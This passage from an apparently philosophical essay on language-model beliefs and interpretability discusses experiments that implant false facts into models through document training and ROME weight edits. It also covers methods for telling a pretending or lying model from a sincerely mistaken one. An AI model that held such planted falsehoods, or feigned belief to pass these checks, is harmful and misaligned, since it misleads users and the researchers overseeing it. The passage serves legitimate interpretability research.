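In one of these comparisons, Slocum and colleagues told an unaltered model to pretend that a falsehood was true. It pretended well on plain questions, but poorly when they also told it to scrutinize its own reasoning. The models trained on documents kept their answers when told to scrutinize their reasoning, so they were probably not just pretending.

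### Stated beliefs and choices

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, looked for mismatches between the probabilities that unedited models state and the decisions they make. Similarly, if a doctor says that a patient almost certainly has kidney disease but sees no point in testing him, we may wonder whether she means it. The study used three kinds of case: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, games of Werewolf (in which players try to work out who is secretly the werewolf), and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict. For each of 500 cases of each kind, the researchers asked for 16 responses. Some were probabilities, and others were decisions, such as whether to order a test or accept a bet at given odds.

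They then supposed that a single number $z$ between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 responses to a case. For a yes-or-no decision $j$,

$$\ln\frac{P_j(\text{yes})}{1-P_j(\text{yes})} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \ln\frac{z}{1-z}$$

Here $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ may differ between decisions but not between cases. If the model has no coherent view about the patients, no choice of $z$ will fit its answers well.

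The equation fit the most capable models well. Smolin and Wilder could estimate $z$ from the stated probabilities alone and use it to predict the decisions, or estimate it from the decisions and predict the probabilities. Their predictions put two cases in the right order roughly 80–95% of the time. The predictions remained accurate for kinds of case and ways of posing the decision that Smolin and Wilder had not used to fit the equation. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the fit. Weaker models were much less predictable.

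This method avoids the label problem that affects truth probes, because the estimate of $z$ depends only on the model's responses, not on whether the patient is ill. If the model is badly wrong about a patient, $z$ will be badly wrong too. But a high $z$ for a healthy patient isn't necessarily a mistake. If 70% of patients with a given set of symptoms have the disease, a model that assigns each of them a probability of 0.7 is correct about all of them, including the healthy ones.

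The method doesn't rule out role-play either. A chatbot that played an overcautious doctor consistently through all 16 questions would fit the equation just as well as a sincerely overcautious one.

Stated views can also affect behaviour on matters that seem remote from them. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models trained on liberal or conservative conversations. The effect on their answers weakened as the questions moved further from the training topics, but the training still affected their results on a separate test of gender bias.

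### Moore's paradox

A person can't sensibly point out her own present false belief. She can say "I used to think it was raining, but it wasn't", but not "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though the second may well be true of her. The philosopher G. E. Moore drew attention to such sentences in 1942. The usual explanation is that by asserting that it is raining, she represents herself as believing it, and then denies that she does.

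Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether 12 language models notice the oddness of sentences like "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." They built sentences from 200 claims, told each model that someone named Robin had sincerely made the statement, and asked whether it made sense. Overall, the models accepted the odd sentences less often than ordinary ones and more often than contradictions, which is also how people rank them. In another version, Robin reads the first half aloud from a worksheet and adds the second half as her own comment. What she says is then no longer odd, and acceptance rose by 53 percentage points on average when the models reasoned before answering.

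So the models can tell saying a sentence from vouching for it, but they may do this by recalling a rule. Zheng and colleagues asked each model which remarks a speaker could make in various states of mind, and separately which states of mind a remark could come from. In the theory they used, a listener infers the speaker's state $s$ from the remark $u$ by

$$P_{\text{listener}}(s \mid u) \propto P(s)\,P_{\text{speaker}}(u \mid s)$$

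If a speaker in state $s$ would never say $u$, a listener who hears $u$ should rule $s$ out. The models broke this rule. In one example, Robin has good evidence that the gate is closed but believes that it is open. As speakers, the models would have her say only that it isn't closed, but as listeners they allowed that she might say "The gate is closed, but I don't believe that". Some of the models mentioned Moore in more than 89% of their reasoning traces.

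All these questions are about Robin's beliefs, so the answers don't show whether the models have any of their own. But the paradox helps explain why it was useful to tell the altered models to answer according to what they really believed. A model that is pretending can switch to saying what it takes to be true, while a model with a sincere false belief can only repeat the error.

### If the answer depends on the context, is there a belief?

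The model trained to believe in inverse-cube gravity used that law to solve physics problems. But when Slocum and colleagues asked it to criticize a text that stated the law, it correctly called the law false. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* suggests that models lack crisp beliefs and have something more like "a collection of belief-like behavioral tendencies". One could draw the stronger conclusion that this model has no belief about gravity, only habits of saying different things in different contexts, and that the same is true of every language model.

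Sensitivity to context counts against belief only when a model's answer changes though the evidence stays the same and only the form of the question differs. Smolin and Wilder therefore separate the information about a case from the instructions about how to respond. A doctor who changes her mind after a blood test isn't being incoherent, and a model whose answer changes when the prompt contains new evidence needn't be either. In their experiments, the most capable models were fairly steady when only the form of the question changed, while weaker models were not. The objection from context is therefore right about some models and some topics, but not all.

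Smolin and Wilder let a model reason about a case, copied the conversation several times at that point, and questioned each copy separately. They found that a model's degree of belief can change considerably as it reasons. The resulting belief may be better attributed to that one conversation than to the model in general. The error about cake is different, since it is in the weights and appears in new conversations.

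The gravity model remains a hard case because its answers conflicted even though the two tasks gave it the same information. We can say that it relies on the false law in calculations and rejects it in criticism. There may be no better answer to the question of what it really believes, as in Schwitzgebel's "in-between" cases. But the cake model's answers were much more uniform, and it would be odd to deny that it has a belief because the gravity model doesn't have a clear one.

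### The edited tower and the implanted cake

In the Eiffel Tower case, describing the model's altered state explains more than saying "it believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome". In the edited matrix, the key for "Eiffel Tower" now retrieves a value that promotes "Rome". This explains why the model answers "Rome", why the edit still works when the prompt is reworded but keeps the name, and why it fails when a prompt starts from Rome or Paris. If the model believed that the tower was in Rome, we would expect it to list the tower among the sights of Rome, but it doesn't. *But is it really in Rome?* also mentions that, after an edit that moved the Louvre to Rome, a model completed "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from" with "Rome". A belief about the Louvre gives no reason to say this, but a retrieved value that promotes "Rome" might easily affect the next place name.

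An engineer may be able to find such an edit without questioning the model. ROME adds the product of one column and one row of numbers to the matrix. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how this form can help identify the edited layer, and how the altered weights can reveal which relation, such as location, the edit changed.

The belief report better explains the model's answers about the journey from Berlin and the nearby sights, because it makes it immediately clear why both are wrong in the same way. But "the model now associates the tower with Rome" would have led us to expect much the same answers.

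The belief description is more useful for the cake model. If we say the model believes that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, we can work out roughly what it will do when the task involves software for an oven, a bakery's repair budget or a debate with a sceptic. These tasks have few words in common, and an association between "cake" and "450" gives little guidance about any of them, because it leaves open whether 450 is the normal temperature, the maximum or a common mistake. We know the procedure that altered the weights, but nobody has described the altered weights themselves in a way that would let us make the same predictions. The alteration need not be very complicated, since Slocum and colleagues also got strong results from updates with the same simple mathematical form as ROME's, though these needed ten passes through the documents.

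Other findings about document training can be explained only by looking at the internal state and how it came about. In early versions of the method, models sometimes mentioned the implanted claim when answering questions that had little to do with it. People who believe something about oven temperatures don't usually mention it in unrelated conversations. The narrow training caused this behavior, and adding ordinary web pages to the documents made it less frequent.

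## What does it add to name a proposition when several fit the same state?

If we can state what the cake model believes in one sentence, we know what to expect from it in many different tasks. Chalmers would like to have sentences like this for everything important that an AI system thinks, and he calls the search for them *propositional interpretability*. But several sentences may fit the same internal state, and whether the system is mistaken may depend on which one we choose.

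### A log of a system's thoughts

Chalmers's main goal is a *thought log*, a running list of a system's attitudes together with their contents. A program would take in the system's weights and activations, and perhaps some facts about its surroundings, and turn them into entries that people can read. His own example is about a game of chess. In much the same format, a log of the Rome model advising a tourist in Lyon might look like this:

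> Goal: The tourist sees the Eiffel Tower.
>
> Judgment (credence 0.97): The Eiffel Tower is in Rome.
>
> Judgment (credence 0.9): If the tourist takes a train to Rome, she can see the Eiffel Tower.
>
> Action: I recommend the train to Rome.

The *credence* is how confident the system is, from 0 to 1.

Anyone can check the entry about the tower's location against an atlas. To check a list of activations or a description of the *circuits* involved (the parts of the network that carry out particular steps), they would first have to find out what those activations or circuits are about. Chalmers would also like each entry to link to the earlier entries that support it and to the mechanisms that produced it. In our example, the links would show that the false judgment about the tower led to the bad advice about the train.

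The labels at the start of each line matter too, because a system can believe, want or only suppose the same content.

The closest thing to a thought log now is probably a *chain of thought*, the text in which many models reason before they answer. It is written in sentences and may mention goals and probabilities. But Chalmers points to evidence that these texts often give the wrong reasons for a model's answer, and they probably leave a lot out. He expected work on thought logs to take decades.

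### Would a better science drop belief?

Some philosophers expect science to abandon the concept of belief, as chemistry abandoned phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off. Patricia and Paul Churchland regard belief and desire as crude notions from *folk psychology*, the everyday theory people use to explain one another. Paul Churchland argued that a mature neuroscience would probably replace this theory, a view called *eliminativism*.

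In 1990 William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued for a similar conclusion from the way neural networks store information. Everyday explanations treat beliefs as separate causes. A tourist might believe both that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and that Romans make good ice cream, but travel to Rome because of only one of these beliefs. They described a small network that had learned to judge whether sentences such as "Dogs have fur" were true. The same weights stored everything it had learned, so they found no separate state that could count as its belief that dogs have fur. They concluded that if human minds work like this network, people have no beliefs.

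The editing experiments with ROME partly answer this question. ROME changes a matrix that many facts share, but on average its edits had little effect on answers about similar subjects. Occasionally they did have side effects, like the one on Barack Obama's origins. This suggests that stored facts are separate to a degree.

Chalmers doesn't think a system needs separate states of this kind to have attitudes. He accepts that "belief" and "desire" may be replaced by better categories, but expects we will always need something like goals and models of the world to explain what AI systems do. This concedes a fair amount to the eliminativists. But even if they are right about belief, it doesn't follow that networks never get anything wrong. A network without separate beliefs could still represent the tower as being in Rome.

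Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, discuss *interpretationism*, a theory that doesn't require any particular internal states. It holds that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They judge such a hypothesis by its accuracy, its power (whether it makes predictions in many circumstances that we can specify independently) and how easily we can derive those predictions. The hypothesis that an apple wants to reach the ground is easy to use but has no power, because we can't say independently when the apple has this desire. Explaining a language model as a predictor of words may be accurate but is hard to use. Interpretationists may say that attributing beliefs to the model is much easier and still mostly accurate.

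One of Lederman and Mahowald's examples shows what such an explanation can add. They asked GPT-4 to describe a historical figure of its choice under an invented name. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who criticized the French monarchy, helped to run the Reign of Terror and was executed. Starlight is plausibly Robespierre, though no text in the training data used that name for him. Suppose the model had added that Starlight died in 1804. We would say that it was wrong about Robespierre, who died in 1794. This error is much easier to see if we say that the model meant the name to refer to Robespierre than if we look only at a record of token probabilities.

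### Stored in advance or worked out when asked

A complete thought log would be infinitely long, because anyone who believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome is also disposed to agree that it is in Rome or Oslo, that it is in Rome or Lima, and so on. Chalmers raises this problem himself and suggests that the log might include only active judgments or the most significant attitudes, or might search for attitudes that meet some criterion.

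A reader on an online forum thought the problem went deeper. One network might store an entry for *p* and, when asked about "*p* or *q*", look up *p* and then apply its general machinery for "or". Another might store a separate entry for "*p* or *q*". If we log the same belief for both networks, we leave out a difference that we may need to predict what they will do in a new situation.

This difference matters when we try to correct a mistake. Suppose both networks output "The tower is in Rome or Oslo", and engineers correct the entry that places it in Rome. The network that derived its answer from that entry will stop giving it, but the network with a separate entry for the answer may well continue, and the engineers will have to find a second error they didn't know about.

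A log that recorded which judgments support which would reveal some of this. The reader considered a similar amendment, which would leave out beliefs that take too much computation to activate, but thought it would then be simpler to describe the circuits. That is probably right for an engineer planning a repair. But in describing the circuits, the reader still says that the network looks up *p* and not "*p* or *q*", and somebody still has to work out that a certain entry is about the tower being in Rome. The objection is therefore stronger against a bare list of beliefs than against naming propositions.

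### Belief or acceptance?

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that researchers should begin by looking inside a model. They describe the usual method as listing the features of a belief, such as Herrmann and Levinstein's standards of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, and then looking for an internal state that has them. They worry mainly that states other than beliefs might have these features too.

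The philosopher Michael Bratman distinguishes belief from *acceptance*. To accept something is to treat it as a good enough basis for action, whether or not one believes it. For example, a gas company's chatbot might treat every report of a smell as a leak and send an engineer, but say, when asked, that only about one in ten of these reports will turn out to be leaks. When an engineer finds no leak, the chatbot hasn't made a mistake, because it never believed there was one. But a probe might find a state that stands for a leak, occurs in many different conversations and guides what the chatbot does. A researcher could easily mistake this state for a false belief.

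According to Friedman and Duede, beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, whereas what we accept depends on what is at stake. To tell them apart, we have to vary the evidence and the stakes and see what changes. They think existing probes are much too coarse for this, and that designing suitable data would be a research task in itself.

The experiments on implanted beliefs give them some support, because arguing with the models distinguished trained falsehoods from prompted ones better than standard truth probes did.

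Friedman and Duede therefore recommend starting with behaviour in many different settings. They give an example from neuroscience about fish that sense their surroundings with weak electric fields. When two of these fish meet, each adjusts its field to avoid interfering with the other's. Researchers had mapped this response using signals that covered the whole fish. They realized that such signals mostly come from other fish, while prey produces narrower ones, only after watching the fish catch prey. They then tried narrower signals and discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

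For a language model, the setting is a conversation. Researchers can vary the model's training and standing instructions, the prompts, the tools it can use and how much of the conversation it can see. In one experiment that Friedman and Duede describe, Geng and colleagues asked models questions such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, and let them choose between single-use and reusable utensils. After the models had read or argued about the issues, their stated opinions shifted and their choices changed accordingly. Friedman and Duede point out that we can report this result without saying the models believe anything.

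We can describe the state without naming a proposition, but we still have to explain why choosing reusable utensils goes with favouring a ban. The choice of cutlery and the political opinion belong together only because of what they are about. Anyone who says that a model's choices shifted "accordingly" has already attributed content to both responses.

Behaviour also has limits as evidence, since a determined liar may act like a sincere believer in every setting researchers try. Friedman and Duede accept that work on propositional interpretability is worth pursuing, though they don't think it will be the largest part of the explanation. So the disagreement is largely about where to start and how much weight to give each kind of evidence.

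### Working out what Karl believes

In 1973 Davidson asked how we could work out what somebody believes and means from behaviour alone, a task he called *radical interpretation*. David Lewis replied in 1974 with a version in which we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including those about his brain, and have to work out his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. Lewis did not think anyone could do this in real life. Chalmers thinks the task is more realistic with an AI system, because researchers can record nearly everything about its computations.

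One difficulty is that we have to work out beliefs and meanings together. When the Rome model prints "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", it may have a false belief about the tower, or it may mean something unusual by "Rome". The table shows how three interpretations apply to two of the model's statements.

| What "Rome" means to the model | "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" | "The Colosseum is in Rome" |
|---|---|---|
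| Rome | False | True |
| Paris | True | False |
| Paris when the subject is the Eiffel Tower, otherwise Rome | True | True |

Davidson advises us to assume that a speaker is mostly right. This counts against interpreting "Rome" as always meaning Paris, because the model would then be wrong about the Colosseum, the Vatican and much else. But the interpretation that makes an exception for the Eiffel Tower fits the advice even better than the obvious one, because it attributes no error to the model.

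We might object that the model also says that tourists can walk from the Colosseum to the Eiffel Tower, a false sentence that doesn't contain the word "Rome". A stubborn interpreter could then give "walk" a special meaning too. Each exception makes the interpretation more contrived, and we will eventually lose patience with it, but that doesn't prove it wrong.

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, argues that this sort of problem threatens thought logs. It applies Quine's indeterminacy to AI systems. Even if we assume that a system is rational, incompatible sets of beliefs and desires may fit everything about it equally well. A log would then have no unique list of thoughts to record, and its entries would depend on the interpreter's earlier choices. The abstract concludes that we must either reject interpretationism or defend constraints strict enough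 to single out one interpretation.

Lewis held that if somebody proved that two very different interpretations of Karl were both perfect, this would only show that we had not yet found all the constraints on interpretation. He presented this as a credo, without arguing for it.

Chalmers is more open to the worry. He says that theories that base a state's content on how a system uses it often leave that content indeterminate, and that philosophers increasingly combine use with information, or what the state correlates with under the right conditions. Internal evidence of this kind could help with the Rome model. If the model has the same pattern of activations for "Rome" whether it is discussing the Eiffel Tower or the Colosseum, and later layers treat the pattern in the same way, there is little reason to think the word changes meaning. Quine would still have expected rival interpretations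 to fit this evidence.

### One small network, 45,702 explanations

Quine's rival translation manuals remain hypothetical, but for a small enough neural network, researchers can list every explanation of a certain kind and count how many pass their tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for networks that compute simple logical functions.

Their main example was a network with two inputs, *A* and *B*, that outputs 1 if exactly one of them is on. Logicians call this function XOR, short for "exclusive or". Between the inputs and the output, the network had only two layers of three units each. An explanation had to say what logical steps the network carries out and which of its parts carry them out. There are many ways to build XOR out of simpler steps, including these two:

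$$(A \lor B) \land \neg(A \land B) \qquad\qquad (A \land \neg B) \lor (\neg A \land B)$$

The formula on the left checks that at least one input is on and that they are not both on. The formula on the right checks whether *A* is on without *B* or *B* without *A*.

Méloux and colleagues searched in two directions. Starting from the network, they tested every circuit that connects the inputs to the output, with everything else removed. Of these, 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then listed the ways of assigning logical steps to each circuit's units that were consistent with its activations, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

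They started instead from two ways of computing XOR and looked for groups of units whose states matched the intermediate steps. A match counted as perfect only if changing the units' states had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each way. Most of the 45,702 explanations were incompatible with one another.

The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. The circuit search found a median of 38 when the middle layers had two units each, and about 910,000 when they had five. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network to compute up to four functions at once reduced the number but did not solve the problem. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

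One unit can support two interpretations, and this matters for error. Suppose, in an example not taken from the study, that a unit adds its two inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. We can interpret an activation above 0.5 as meaning "at least one input is on", or an activation above 1.5 as meaning "both inputs are on".

| Inputs that are on | Activation | "At least one is on" | "Both are on" |
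|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | No | No |
| One | 1 | Yes | No |
| Both | 2 | Yes | Yes |

Both interpretations are right in every row. Suppose a researcher sets the activation to 1 while both inputs are off. The unit is now wrong if it represents whether at least one input is on, but still right if it represents whether both are on, because its activation is below 1.5. So two interpretations can both imply that a network never makes a mistake in normal use, but differ on whether it has made one after an intervention.

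In this case we could look at what the later layers do. If they compute XOR from this unit alone, they must respond one way to 1 and another way to both 0 and 2. "How many inputs are on" would then describe the information they use better than either other interpretation. But the 159 matches in the study had already passed a test of causal effects, so such tests don't always leave a single explanation.

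Méloux and colleagues showed that certain tests can't settle which of several rival interpretations of a neural network is right. This is weaker than Quine's claim that no further facts would settle such a question, so it doesn't show that he was right about neural networks. They suggest stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. They also acknowledge that very large language models may behave differently from toy networks, though they think somebody would have to show why the problem disappears.

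They also consider a more relaxed view, on which an explanation is good enough if it lets us predict and control the network, even if others would work as well. Physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying quantities and make identical predictions. This attitude is sensible if we only want to predict what a network will do. But if we want to know whether the network is mistaken, we can't accept two explanations when it is mistaken according to only one of them.

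### When does the choice matter?

Rival contents are *harmless*, for our purposes, if they have the same truth value in every possible case. For contents $C_1$ and $C_2$ and possible worlds *w*:

$$C_1 \text{ and } C_2 \text{ are harmless rivals} \iff \forall w\,(C_1 \text{ is true in } w \leftrightarrow C_2 \text{ is true in } w)$$

Some rival interpretations of a state are harmless because if the state is false on one, it is false on the other. "There's a rabbit" and "There's a rabbit stage" are one such pair. The labels "black" and "mine" for a disc in Othello are another, as long as we take account of whose turn it is.

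"Harmless" means only that the choice between propositions doesn't affect whether the state is false. By this definition, the choice between 7 + 5 = 13 and 7 + 5 = 14 is also harmless, because neither could be true. We would still want to know which one a cashier believed before correcting her or checking her change.

Networks that always give the same answers can also differ in ways that matter for repairing them. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) detect such differences without stating an interpretation. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that carries out one also carries out the other. They create variants of a network that should share its interpretation by altering parts that don't affect its performance on a task. They then check whether the network's activations are more similar to those of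 its variants than to those of another network. If the activations are not more similar to the variants', the two networks probably work in the same way.

One test of the method used networks that determine whether a list of ten numbers contains every number from 1 to 10. Some sorted the list first, while others counted and looked for duplicates. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity averaged 0.43 among the networks that sorted and 0.01 between those that sorted and those that counted. So the method can distinguish networks that get the same answers in different ways. But we can know that two networks work alike without knowing what their states are about.

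*Harmful* rival propositions differ in truth value in at least one possible case. Friedman and Duede worry that a probe for truth might instead detect what is reasonable, what ordinary people believe they know, or what experts widely believe.

These labels stop fitting the same statements where people are wrong. Suppose a state is active when a model considers "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon". Suppose it is also active when a model trained only on text from before 1980 considers "Stress and acid cause most stomach ulcers". Doctors generally believed this at the time, but researchers later found that a bacterium was usually responsible.

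| What the state means | Great Wall | Ulcers |
|---|---|---|
| The statement is true | Wrong | Wrong |
| Experts believe the statement | Wrong | Right |
| Most people believe the statement | Right | Right |

Everything inside the model is the same in each row. Only our choice of content determines whether the state counts as false, so we need a reason for that choice.

### Simplicity, training and use

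Simplicity helps rule out contrived interpretations, such as the one on which "Rome" changes its meaning when the subject is the Eiffel Tower, but it does little more. It could not single out one explanation even for the XOR network. Méloux and colleagues also ask whether we should dismiss a completely different explanation just because it involves one more unit. "True" is simpler than "widely believed" in English, but it may well be easier for a network trained on text to track what people write than what an astronaut would see.

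Training history can decide between two contents only if some training cases fit one but not the other. If developers rewarded a model for saying that the Wall isn't visible from the Moon, although most of its training text contradicted this, they selected for truth over common opinion in that case. If every statement they rewarded was both true and widely believed, the history fits both contents equally well, as it did for the network that had never seen a cow at night. Truth and expert opinion are especially hard to separate in this way unless developers can check an answer without asking an expert, as they can with computer programs.

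Causal use seems more promising. Researchers could reverse the state for the statement about the Great Wall, then ask the model to advise an astronaut who wants to photograph the Wall from the Moon and to forecast what most people would say if asked whether it is visible from there. If only the forecast changes, the state probably stands for common opinion. If the advice changes, the model is relying on the state as a guide to what is there. The forecast may change too, since what we think is often our best guide to what other people think. To rule out mere acceptance, the researchers would also have to vary how much the astronaut would lose if the advice were wrong.

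Someone could still insist that the state stands for common opinion, and that the model acts on whatever most people believe. This would predict the same advice, which tells the astronaut to point her camera at something she can't see. So in the functional sense of "belief", the model has a false belief about the Wall on either interpretation. Engineers still need to know where the error is. If it is in the state, they should correct the state. If it is in the step from what people believe to what is there, they should leave the state alone, because the model is right about what people believe, and stop the model from treating common opinion as fact.
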